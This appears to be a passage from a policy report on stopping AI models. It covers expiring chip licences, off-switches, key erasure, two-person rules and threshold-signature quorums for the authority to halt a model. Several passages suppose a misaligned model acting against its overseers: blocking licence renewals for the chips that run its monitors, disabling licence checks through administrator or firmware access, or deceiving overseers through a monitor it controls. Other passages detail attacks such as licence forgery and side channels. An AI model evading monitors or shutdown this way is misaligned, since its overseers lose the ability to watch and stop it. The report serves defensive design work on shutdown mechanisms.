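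Step 2 could use the confidential computing described earlier. *EnclaveX* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100, H200, GB100 and GB200 among the chips that support it. Nobody has yet built the off-switch itself. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It placed off-switches in hardware, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing in the "requires R&D" category, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise gave hardware-enabled mechanisms its lowest readiness grade.

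The firmware version could arrive sooner. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Petrie also thought the change would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021. These estimates come from one researcher who didn't have access to the manufacturer's designs.

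The example company wouldn't have to wait for either. Barnett and colleagues gave their highest readiness grade to data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips. The program that assigns work to the company's chips could check every minute for a current licence and stop the running copies of the model when the licence lapsed. An administrator could disable this check, and a model with an administrator's access might be able to as well. The check would suit an agency that trusts the company or keeps an inspector in the building.

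### The length of a licence

If each licence lasts for a time L and the chips renew it every r, where r is shorter than L, the chips halt between L − r and L after the agency starts refusing renewals, depending on when they last renewed. The same range applies if the connection fails, because the chips cannot distinguish a refusal from an outage. An outage shorter than L − r therefore never stops the model, and one longer than L always does.

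| Licence length (L) | Renewal interval (r) | Time from refusal to halt | Longest outage sure to be harmless | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours | 8,760 |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55 to 60 minutes | 55 minutes | 105,120 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 9 to 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 525,600 |

The length of the licence therefore determines both how quickly an overseer can stop the model and how easily a fault can stop it by accident. Renewing more often helps only a little. With 24-hour licences, renewing every minute instead of every hour would raise the longest tolerable outage from 23 hours to almost 24, and refusing renewal would still take a day to stop the model.

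How much a short licence disrupts the model depends on how often the connection fails and for how long. Suppose the renewals used the doubly encrypted link described earlier, which would be down for about 17.5 hours a year. If that downtime came in one-hour breaks, 10-minute licences would stop the model 17 or 18 times a year. Licences of 24 hours would keep it running through all of those breaks, and even through a single break of 17.5 hours.

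Short licences are also hard to fit under the cap on outbound data. Petrie estimates that sending the nonces takes about 10 kilobytes. That is enough for some 600 nonces, so the estimate is presumably for one chip. If the company runs 100 copies of its model on ten chips each, a full round of requests comes to 10 megabytes and takes 80 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. Renewal every minute would therefore exceed the link's capacity, while hourly renewal would use about 2 percent of it. Security staff would dislike this traffic anyway, because random numbers look just like encrypted pieces of stolen weights. Equipment inside the facility could combine the thousand requests into one short digest for the agency to sign, but everyone would then have to trust another device.

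Incoming licences also go through the screening described earlier. A site with no outside connection could have them delivered by hand, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests for military and industrial systems. If the courier comes once a day, a licence can't last much less than two days.

Some of the safeguards work only with long licences. A chip that permanently burns one fuse for each licence it uses needs about 2,000 fuses for five years of daily renewals, but 2.6 million for renewals every minute. Petrie's 2025 paper also sketches a block that uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the usual methods. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After about 100 monthly licences, an attacker who recorded them all would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next licence, which takes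 roughly a year at one try per second. With hourly licences, the attacker would know that much of the secret in about four days.

Switching from 24-hour to 10-minute licences in a crisis would not stop a model any sooner than refusing to renew its licence, because the switch takes effect only after the existing 24-hour licences expire. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar adjustment for firmware updates, which chips would need every three months or at an interval that the authorities could shorten or lengthen.

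It is better to use an expiring licence as a backstop for an ordinary stop command. The command can take effect in seconds, and if someone blocks it, the licence limits how long they can keep the model running. With 24-hour licences, a company that ignores an order can run the model for at most another day. That may be acceptable in a legal dispute, but it's far too long if the model is attacking other companies' computers, so the operators would still need a switch in the building for that case.

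A missed renewal also warns the operators before a licence expires. They have 23 hours to move the hospital and the power company to their fallbacks if licences last 24 hours, but only nine minutes if licences last 10 minutes. A chip whose licence expires stops abruptly rather than in stages, and the other nine chips running the same copy of the model stop too.

### Stolen keys and blocked renewals

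Anyone who steals the agency's private signing key can issue unlimited licences, so the agency can no longer stop chips by refusing renewals. The thief cannot use the key to halt chips, because a licence can only add to a chip's allowance. A stolen key for stop commands, by contrast, would let the thief halt chips that should be running. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together.

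Wiring the public key into the chip prevents the owner from substituting another key, but it also prevents the agency from replacing the key if the matching signing key leaks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A public key stored in firmware can be replaced, but then anyone who obtains the manufacturer's own signing key can install firmware that has no licence check. Losing every copy of the agency's signing key would be just as serious, because the chips would stop permanently. Keeping backups in several places prevents this but gives a thief more opportunities to steal the key.

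An attacker without any key can halt everything by blocking renewals for longer than a licence lasts. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last days and arranging other ways to deliver renewals, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. This is a sound defence for a scheme against chip smuggling, where a few days hardly matter, but it rules out a quick shutdown. The firmware design has a similar weakness because a chip can hold several licences in reserve to avoid interruptions. If a chip held ten one-day licences, refusing to issue more would take ten days to stop it. The agency could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

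Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting some work from licensing. An authority could sign a particular model as safe, and chips would run it even without a licence. The hospital in the example could then rely on an older, approved model during any interruption. They acknowledge that nobody can withdraw such an approval if the model later proves dangerous.

The attacker might also be an AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open problems how to stop a misaligned AI from using an off-switch to shut down other AI. A model that could block licence renewals for the chips running its monitors would stop its overseers from seeing what it was doing, without tampering with the monitoring software. Those monitors need either a separate supply of licences or chips that run without them.

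### Owners who tamper with the chips

The company owns its chips and could try to disable the check, so Petrie proposes repeating it in many blocks, each next to circuits that the chip needs. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging those circuits. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5 percent of an H100.

Ansari doubts that such a small block could also resist side-channel attacks, in which someone works out what a circuit is doing from its power use or radio emissions. Smartcards' protections against these attacks take up space and power that the estimate leaves out. Because the repeated blocks are identical, one design flaw also affects them all. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip.

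Ansari compares the blocks with two alternatives. The first, proposed by Petrie and colleagues, is a single guarding processor in a sealed enclosure. It is easier to protect physically, but the whole scheme depends on it, and nobody has published its effect on speed. The second uses the counters already in current chips. It costs least but is the easiest to defeat, because the chips' designers meant the counters for finding faults and made them accessible through firmware.

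How much protection is enough depends on the owner. Ansari distinguishes three kinds:

- Commercial firms would mostly try altered firmware or look for flaws in the licence check, which signed firmware can largely prevent.
- Well-funded criminal or private groups could also try side-channel attacks, or disturb the voltage so that a chip skips the check.
- States can cut into a chip and edit its circuits, though hardly on thousands of chips. Their better option is to plant a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

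Ansari argues that protection against states should make tampering detectable by inspectors later, as in nuclear safeguards, because perfect resistance is out of reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes firmware licences on current chips as very unlikely to be secure against states, but suggests that security cameras might make up for this where inspectors have access. The example company is a commercial owner in a known building under the agency's jurisdiction, so tampering would be risky for it and fairly easy to find. A model with control over the firmware is the harder adversary inside that building, but it cannot tamper with a circuit that no software can change.

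### Chips without the feature

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware licensing, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if the firms started today, the two steps together would take five and a half to eight years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* replies that rules often start with new products, as with the phase-out of leaded petrol, and that the share of older chips shrinks as the total grows. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and all new chips had the feature, chips without it would make up an eighth of total capacity after three years.

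That reply works for limits on training, which takes huge numbers of chips, but it does not help much against theft. The model in the example needs only about ten chips to run, and ten old chips will be easy to find for many years. An expiring permission applies to the chip, not the weights, so a thief who copies the decrypted file to older hardware needs no licence. To cover stolen copies, the company would have to encrypt the weights so that only licensed chips could ever read them, as with the PAL-like lock.

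The objection hardly matters for the company's own facility, since the company can buy suitable chips once they exist or update the firmware of those it has. The company should also require expiring permission for the machines outside the enclave that run the model's research programs.

### Distrust among foreign buyers

If a chip stops running unless a government renews its approval, that government has power over every buyer. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and rates the political feasibility of disablement as speculative, because few countries would accept such dependence on the United States. Nvidia's opposition to kill switches reflects the same commercial problem.

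US legislators have so far avoided the issue. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in late 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, aims to detect smuggled chips by checking their location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft does not require kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, with on-site audits as one option. The chip industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible, but a sponsor of the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Developers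 have already demonstrated location checks on H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

A location check can easily become an off-switch. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should work only if they prove where they are. Whoever runs the servers that confirm the location could then halt a chip by not answering it. Petrie and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that chips contact the servers anonymously and accept confirmation from several countries.

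Other ways of addressing foreign buyers' distrust also reduce the seller's power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a scheme in which the buyer's own chips approve the licences while the other side monitors the traffic. This might well satisfy a wary buyer, but the other side can see how much computing takes place without being able to stop it. An overseer who needs to stop foreign chips has to keep some ability to refuse licences, and no technical change will make buyers welcome that.

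### Erasing keys when someone tampers

Zeroization is the automatic erasure of secret keys when a device detects tampering. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip and its guarding processor. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the device wipes its secrets, including the private key it uses to prove its identity. It can also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection circuit is separate from the guarding processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

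A thief who opens such a device finds no key for decrypting the weights and cannot pass the device off as genuine to get new licences. This works only if the device erases its secrets before the thief can extract them. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the designers of FIPS 140-3, the main standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware, did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. It reports estimates that developing something that would resist them would take 18 months to four years.

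The same reaction can destroy data the company and its overseers need. If an enclosure held the only key to the weights, an earthquake, a careless technician or a saboteur could set off the reaction, and the company would lose its model. Investigators could lose the contents of the chip's memory, which might show what the model was doing just before an incident, and a guilty insider might open the enclosure to destroy that evidence.

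Keeping copies elsewhere solves most of this. The company can keep a spare key for the stored weights in a different place, under someone else's control. It can also send signed records to a separate machine as the model works, though anything the chip has not sent before the erasure is lost. Signatures made before the erasure remain valid, because checking them takes only the public key.

### Stopping a model without destroying it

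An expired licence and an erased key can both end a running copy, but they differ in what they leave behind.

| Event | What stops | What remains | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence expires | The copies on the affected chips | Stored weights, keys and chips | A new licence |
| A chip erases its keys | The copies using that chip | Stored weights and other chips | A reset or replacement chip, and a spare key if that chip held the only one in use |
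| A chip blows its fuses | The same copies, and the chip for good | Stored weights and other chips | A new chip |
| The company destroys every key to the stored weights | Future starts only | Files that nobody can read | Training the model again |

The company has to halt the running copies before it destroys the keys to the stored weights. Those copies have already decrypted what they need, so destroying the keys alone doesn't stop them. If the company destroyed the keys first, the only usable weights left would be in the memory of the copies it was trying to stop.

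An expired licence should also never trigger erasure of the model's weights. Expiry is safe to automate because a new licence reverses it. Linking it to erasure would make a stolen machine wipe itself once it was cut off from its authority. But it would also let an attacker destroy the model by blocking renewals for a day, and an outage that should have interrupted service for a few hours would lose the results of a training run.

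Overseers usually have good reasons to preserve a model they have stopped. Investigators may need to run it again in isolation to find out why it misbehaved and whether other models trained the same way have the same fault. But any preserved copy could be stolen. To reduce that risk, the company could keep a single encrypted copy offline and give the key to a party that has no access to the file. The copy would be kept until the investigation is over and someone with the authority to destroy it decides whether to do so.

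## Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before an operation can proceed. Organisations adopt such rules because they cannot be certain that any one employee is trustworthy. For example, if one party keeps an encrypted copy of a stopped model and another keeps the key, neither can run the model alone. The rules suit operations such as copying the weights, but if a shutdown also needs two people, either of them can prevent it.

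### Presence, approval and split secrets

The oldest form of the two-person rule requires two people to be in the room. The US military has "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any work on nuclear weapons or their critical parts. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) requires each person to understand the task well enough to notice a wrong act promptly, and to step in to stop it. A guard at the entrance does not count as a partner for someone inside. Giving a lone person the opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if they do nothing.

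Requiring people to enter a machine room in pairs protects against tampering by hand, but only if the companion understands what they see. An electrician accompanying an engineer would probably not recognise a malicious command on the screen. Neither of them can see what someone else is doing over the network.

A two-person rule can also apply to commands sent over a network. One person enters the command, and the system holds it until a second authorised person, possibly in another city, approves it. Neither a thief with one stolen password nor a corrupt engineer acting alone can then export the weights. However, an administrator who can alter the approval software can supply both approvals.

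The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes a Minuteman missile launch centre where two officers had to turn their keys in unison, on switches 12 feet apart so one person could not turn both. The launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post, so one crew could not launch the missiles alone. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base, several crews together can override a single crew that tries to block an authorised launch.

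If two people each hold part of a secret, neither ever has the whole password or key, so there is no approval software to bypass. But the method of splitting matters. With the four-digit lock described earlier, each person held half of the number and had only 100 possibilities left to try. At ten seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes, compared with about 28 hours for all 10,000.

A better method gives one person a random digit for each digit of the code. The other person gets the digit that must be added to the random one to produce the real one, ignoring tens. If the real digit is 7 and the random digit is 9, the second person gets 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7. Neither share alone rules out any possible code, so each holder knows no more about the code than an outsider. But if either share is lost, the code is lost too, and the machine that combines the shares briefly holds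 the whole code. In one maintenance procedure, the Air Force avoids combining secrets by putting two combination locks on the same door and forbidding any team member to know both combinations.

The SL5 Task Force draws on all three versions, with two people present in Red Zones and either approvals or split secrets for operations on weights.

### NIST's warning about emergencies

NIST's *SP 800-53*, the catalogue that the SL5 draft adapts, includes the approval version as control AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization". An organisation lists its sensitive commands and actions, and its systems carry them out only after two authorised people approve. NIST gives insider threats as the reason, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental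 safety".

An urgent AI shutdown is a response of this kind. NIST wrote the sentence for computer systems in general, but it also applies to the conflict between weight security and shutdown. A control that stops an insider from misusing a system can also delay someone trying to protect the public.

Tenable's *AC-3(2)* reproduces the older, firmer wording, under which organisations "do not require" dual authorisation in such situations. Under the current text, they only have to consider the risk, so a company could do that, require two approvals for shutdown anyway, and still comply.

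The Air Force allows a clearer exception to its two-person rule. Personnel may depart from the rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but they must report doing so. War exercises do not count as emergencies. An AI company could similarly let an operator shut a system down alone in an emergency and explain afterwards.

### The case for one person to stop and two to restart

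A second approval is worth waiting for when delay is cheap and a mistake is permanent. Copying the weights is the clearest example, because an hour's wait rarely hurts anyone and the company cannot recall a stolen copy. An emergency stop is usually the opposite, since the delay may do the damage and the company can restart a model that someone stopped by mistake. This suggests different rules for different actions:

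| Action | People needed | What one insider could do alone without a two-person rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Two | Steal the model |
| Start a model | Two | Run it without authorisation |
| End the running copies or cut the power | One | Interrupt the service, which the company accepts as a risk |
| Restart after a stop | Two | Cancel a justified stop |
| Delete the weights or destroy every key | Two | Destroy the model for good |

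US law sets different rules for stopping and restarting work on offshore oil and gas platforms. The Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to let all personnel stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge must ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way. Work may resume when the individual with "ultimate work authority" on the platform decides that the danger is over, and someone must record that decision in writing. A restart needs approval from only one senior person, but the worker who wants to resume the job cannot authorise it.

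The argument for this asymmetry has three premises, and each of them holds only under certain conditions.

*A false stop does less harm than a failure to stop.* With the error rates used earlier, requiring two people to stop the model misses 19 percent of real demands, while requiring only one misses 10 percent. If we again assume a 1 percent chance of a false vote each week and one real demand every ten years, letting one person stop the model adds about 0.51 false stops a year and prevents 0.009 missed stops. This is worthwhile if a missed stop is more than about 57 times as bad as a false one. At $1 million per false stop, the threshold is $57 million, and the damage from a serious cyberattack or a release of dangerous capabilities could easily exceed that.

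False stops also increase with the number of people who can stop the model. If ten people had this power, each with the same error rate, the company would have about five false stops a year. The offshore rule gives the power to every worker, but a worker can usually stop one job without halting the platform. An AI company might let any engineer stop their own experiment and reserve a complete stop for trained operators.

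Stopping a model can also do more harm than leaving it running if the model is a safeguard. For example, a saboteur could stop a model that detects intrusions just before breaking in. A stop order from one person should therefore leave monitoring systems running, or switch to a replacement before stopping them.

A mistaken shutdown is largely reversible unless it destroys the stored weights. NIST's catalogue makes a similar distinction, listing dual authorisation specifically for deleting backups and wiping storage media. A company can therefore follow the catalogue while requiring two people to authorise destroying the weights but only one to authorise an ordinary shutdown.

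*The company can identify a lone saboteur and restart quickly.* An incident at a Belgian nuclear plant counts against both parts of this premise. On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor opened a valve designed to drain the steam turbine's 65,000 litres of lubricating oil in a fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators blamed an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but ended their seven-year enquiry without identifying anyone. There was no camera near the valve and the badge system was poor. According to *Doel 4*, an account by the plant's operator, Electrabel, the turbine seized and was badly damaged, and it took 600 people until 19 December, 136 days after the incident, to get the plant running again.

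However, the damaged turbine caused the long outage, not the automatic shutdown. Ending an AI model's running copies does not damage machinery. Requiring two people to approve use of the reactor's stop button would not have prevented the sabotage, because the saboteur did not need the button. Requiring two people to be present might have, and the plant introduced a "four eyes" rule for strategic areas afterward. An AI company could likewise require two people to be present near cooling pumps and power equipment, and let either of them press the stop switch.

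Doel also shows that identifying a saboteur takes preparation. A camera above the stop switch records who pressed it without delaying the shutdown. Until the company catches the person, the damage depends mostly on how long each restart takes. If an unidentified employee stops the model once a week, it is down about 1 percent of the time if each restart takes two hours, but 29 percent if each takes two days.

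### How well a second person checks

Hospitals have tested second checks more thoroughly than AI companies have. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of required checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. Usually the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and such checks did not significantly reduce errors.

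*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found the second check of medicines "performative at best". Wards lacked the staff and time for it, and nurses thought it unnecessary for familiar medicines. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30 percent. The paper also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers make fewer errors than one, partly because most of the studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

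A rough calculation shows that a two-person rule adds little protection if the second person rarely checks requests independently. Suppose the first person makes a dangerous mistake in 10 percent of requests, and an independent second person catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. Then 1 percent of requests go through with a mistake. If only one check in a hundred is independent and the others catch nothing, about 9.9 percent go through with a mistake, compared with 10 percent if there were no second person.

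Unlike nurses' checks, which guard against honest mistakes, approvals for copying weights guard mainly against theft. Even an inattentive approver hinders a thief somewhat, because the thief has to make a request that leaves a record and that somebody might question. But a thief who knows that colleagues approve any familiar-looking request will imitate one.

Nuclear crews have lapses too, despite strict selection and the threat of punishment. Minuteman officers may take turns to nap in the launch centre, but both must be awake whenever its blast door is open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished two crews in 2013 for breaking this rule, one in North Dakota and one in Montana. Both the commander and the deputy were punished in each case, so neither officer had acted as an effective check on the other. The general in charge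 blamed discipline, not training. According to the magazine, the violations did not compromise the missiles' security. It is hard to estimate from two known cases how often crews break the rule unnoticed.

The Air Force also now claims less for the rule. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the rule ensures that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. In the 2020 instruction, the goal is to "minimize and detect" opportunities for such an act. An AI company should expect no more from its own rule, and should keep the limit on outbound data even when two people have approved every transfer.

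### Hard cases

The SL5 draft would put two cleared people in the Red Zone, but the second might be a technician with no authority over the model. If a stop needed two operators, one working alone on the night shift would have to phone a colleague. If colleagues answered within ten minutes four times out of five, one emergency in five would wait longer than that. The nuclear industry deals with this by giving authority to whoever is on duty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *SSG-76* recommends having at least one authorised operator at a reactor's controls at all times. It makes operators responsible for shutting down the reactor if the automatic system fails to do so, and has the shift supervisor take over the plant manager's responsibilities outside working hours. An AI company could similarly give its night operator written authority to stop the model first and call for help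 afterwards.

If a model can be stopped only when two people agree, either of them can block the shutdown without giving a reason. Letting one person stop it means that any argument happens after the model has halted. The power to refuse is useful when someone wants to restart the model, but a manager in a hurry may look for someone more willing to approve it. To discourage this, the company should record each refusal with its reasons and show the record to the next person asked.

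A second operator protects against a faulty monitor only by checking a different source of information. If both operators rely on the same monitor, both will probably vote to stop when it wrongly shows danger, and neither will when it wrongly shows calm. The IAEA advises an operator who closes a valve remotely to check that the flow has stopped, as well as checking the valve's position indicator. In the example facility, the second operator could look at the racks' electricity use and at network traffic measured by separate equipment. Neither operator should rely on a summary written by the model they are deciding whether to stop.

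An attacker who wants to keep the model running has to intimidate only one operator if a stop requires two to agree, but all three if any of three can stop it alone. The two-person rule is more useful against an attacker who wants a copy of the weights or a restart, because they have to intimidate both approvers, which is harder if the approvers work in different places. The company can also give approvers a duress code that appears to work but silently alerts security. A stop made under threat should still take effect, because the company can reverse it once the operator is safe.

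An employee might stop the model for private reasons, such as to support a strike, to profit from a fall in the share price or out of anger, like the technician who cut the power to California's grid control centre. Checking motives in advance would again require a second person's approval, which would delay the shutdown. The offshore rule protects people who stop work because of an imminent danger, so the employer can still investigate afterwards and discipline someone who had no such reason. The employer should be lenient about honest mistakes, or its operators will hesitate to stop the model, as pilots hesitate to abort a bad landing.

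A company that suspects an employee can remove their access before they act, and NIST has a control for disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. But a manager who wanted to prevent a stop could misuse this power against an operator who was about to order one. When the company removes an operator's access, it should therefore have another operator with the same authority take over immediately.

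### Authority to restart

The stop program should set a lock that prevents any copy of the model from starting until two people release it. Otherwise, a manager could restart the model alone within a minute of an operator stopping it. The lock has to cover the weights, not just the copies that were running, so that nobody can get around it by starting a new copy from the same file.

The two approvers should have different interests. One could be a senior operator who understands the incident, and the other someone whose work the stop has not interrupted. The safety engineer on duty at a nuclear plant is a suitable model for the second role. Under the IAEA's guidance, this engineer oversees the plant's safety independently and advises the shift supervisor. Each approver should examine the original records before hearing the other's opinion, as the review of double-checking recommends for nurses.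 They should then write down what caused the stop and why it is safe to resume. If they can't find the cause, they could restart one copy in isolation, without access to outside tools, and study it there.

Routine restarts should require fewer approvals. A company that runs 100 copies of a model and restarts each one every 30 days makes about 1,200 restarts a year. If each restart needed two fresh approvals, the approvers would soon sign without looking, much as the nurses did with familiar medicines. One pair of approvals could cover a month of planned maintenance, as long as it expired as soon as anyone stopped the model in an emergency.

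The approvers also have to be available. If both are asleep when someone stops the model by mistake at three in the morning, the hospital in the example may have to wait until eight. An on-call rota with a one-hour response time would cut that wait from five hours to one. In the meantime, the operator on duty could act alone to start the older fallback model, if two people had approved this in advance.

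An automatic monitor can safely be allowed to stop the model on its own, as a lone operator can, if false alarms are rare enough. It should never count as one of the two approvers for a restart, because a model that had taken control of the monitor would then have to deceive only one person.

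## Dividing the authority to stop among several institutions

The two people in a two-person rule usually work for the same company, so one manager can pressure both. A company can reduce this risk through distributed kill authority, in which several independent parties, including outsiders, hold the power to stop a system. In the example facility, the operators and the leadership count as one party because they answer to the same board. The cloud provider, the government agency and the outside evaluator are three more, and a foreign government could be a fifth.

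The parties can share the power in three ways:

- *Any one party can stop the system.* Each party has its own stop key, and the facility ends the running copies as soon as it receives one valid order.
- *A quorum must agree to stop it.* The facility ends the running copies only when, say, three of the five parties have signed the order.
- *A quorum must keep agreeing to let it run.* The permission to run expires unless, say, three of the five parties sign the renewal.

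A missing signature favors continuing under one quorum rule and stopping under the other. Suppose an attacker cuts off two of the five parties. If stopping takes three signatures, all three remaining parties must agree to stop, so the attack makes the model harder to shut down. If running takes three signatures, all three must agree to continue, so any one of them can halt the model by refusing.

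### Secret sharing and threshold signatures

Parties can split a secret key so that any group of a chosen size can use it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 17, for example, 20 becomes 3.

Let the secret be 5. Someone picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. The first, second and third parties get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody gets.

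Any two parties can recover it. The first and second see that the line rises by 3 in one step, so its value at zero is 8 − 3 = 5. The first and third see a rise of 6 in two steps and reach the same answer.

One party alone learns nothing about the secret. The first party knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 10, a slope of 15 would fit, because 10 + 15 = 25, which wraps around to 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and the slope was chosen at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. If the numbers didn't wrap around, a party who knew that the slope was positive could rule out every secret of 8 or more.

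A rule that needs three parties uses a parabola instead of a line, since two points don't determine a parabola. Real keys use a prime number hundreds of bits long instead of 17.

The parties can also refresh their shares without changing the secret, by adding a random line that is zero at x = 0. Adding 4x turns the shares 8, 11 and 14 into 12, 2 and 9, which still give 5. A thief who combined the first party's old share with the second party's new one would get 14 instead of 5. A thief who steals one share this year and another next year therefore gains nothing, if the parties delete their old shares.

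When a secret key is split into shares, the machine that recombines them briefly holds the whole key. Threshold signatures remove this weak point. Each party signs with its own share, and anyone can merge the partial signatures into a complete one. In a toy version, signing means multiplying the key by a number representing the message, here 6. With a key of 5, the full signature is 5 × 6 = 30, or 13 modulo 17. The first two parties hold the shares 8 and 11, and the key equals 2 × 8 − 11. The first party therefore computes 2 × 8 × 6, which gives 11 modulo 17, and the second computes −11 × 6, which gives 2. These add up to the correct signature, 13, without either party calculating the key. Anyone could recover the key from this toy signature by dividing by 6, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that is easy to carry out but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

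Threshold signatures are already in commercial use. People who help run the cryptocurrency network Ethereum must keep a signing key online, and *Native DVT for Ethereum staking* describes systems that share the key among several computers and work correctly as long as more than two-thirds of them are honest. It also describes the setup as complicated. Decryption can be shared in the same way. A paper abstract in the news pages of the cryptographers' association, IACR (2025), describes schemes in which any *t* of *K* parties can decrypt a message. Such a scheme would suit the key that starts a model.

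An AI chip that checks licences receives only one ordinary signature and needs only one public key to verify it. The parties can therefore replace one of their members by issuing new key shares, without changing the chip. However, the chip cannot detect how many parties signed. If someone secretly reissued the shares so that one party could sign alone, the chip would still accept that party's licences. A chip could instead store five public keys and count the signatures itself, but then replacing a party would require changing the chip.

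### How many refusals stop a system

Suppose that *k* of *n* parties must consent for a system to run, and that *m* of them refuse. That leaves *n − m* parties who may consent. The system halts when this number is smaller than *k*, so *m* must be larger than *n − k*. The smallest such number is

*m* = *n − k* + 1

If a system may run only while at least *k* of *n* parties consent, stopping it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five parties, that means three refusals under a three-of-five rule, two under a four-of-five rule, and one under a five-of-five rule. An attacker who wants to keep the system running needs *k* consents, which they may steal, forge or extort. Raising *k* therefore makes the permission harder to steal and the system easier to stop.

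The drawback is more false stops, because a party that is offline also fails to consent. The table uses the voting formulas given earlier and assumes that each party has an 80 percent chance of refusing when a stop is justified and a 2 percent chance of failing to sign in an ordinary week.

| Rule for running | Consents an attacker needs | Refusals that stop the system | Justified stops that fail | False stops with weekly renewal |
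|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-five | 1 | 5 | 67% | Practically never |
| Two-of-five | 2 | 4 | 26% | Practically never |
| Three-of-five | 3 | 3 | 5.8% | One in about 250 years |
| Four-of-five | 4 | 2 | 0.7% | One in about 5 years |
| Five-of-five | 5 | 1 | 0.03% | About 5 a year |

These figures depend on the parties acting independently. If they do, four-of-five looks attractive, since one false stop in five years is a modest drawback compared with cutting failures from 5.8 to 0.7 percent.

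When every key holder must take part, losing one share makes the key unusable. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes a 2025 online election held by an association of cryptographers, in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. All three had to take part (*k* = *n* = 3) so that no two could collude to read individual votes. One trustee accidentally lost his part, and nobody could count the votes. The association decided to repeat the election under a two-of-three rule, which accepts some risk of collusion. An AI company that lost the key to the only copy of its weights would have to train the model again, which would cost more than repeating an election.

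As with any expiring permission, a quorum's refusal to renew takes effect only when the current permission runs out, and it does not stop stolen copies on chips that don't require one. A thief who has collected *k* shares can also sign renewals indefinitely, however many of the real holders refuse.

### Votes and vetoes in the Minuteman force

The Minuteman missile force is the best-documented case of separate crews sharing a dangerous power. The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), a declassified review by scientists and officials, describes the design as it stood about a year before the first missile was due to enter service. Each squadron had 50 missiles and five underground control centres, each staffed by two officers.

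A launch order from one centre primed the missiles, and an order from a second centre started the launch. The equipment at each silo recorded which centre had sent the first order and ignored further launch orders from it, so one centre could not supply both. If no second order came, the first took effect after six hours, in case an attack had destroyed the other centres.

The other centres could block a launch with an inhibit order, which put the missiles on hold. But an enemy agent in one centre could have used this power to keep the squadron from launching, so the designers let a second launch order override the inhibit order. This was a two-of-five rule, so preventing a launch required four centres to refuse. That made sense for a force that had to work during a nuclear war, but an AI company that copied the numbers would get a system that is very hard to stop.

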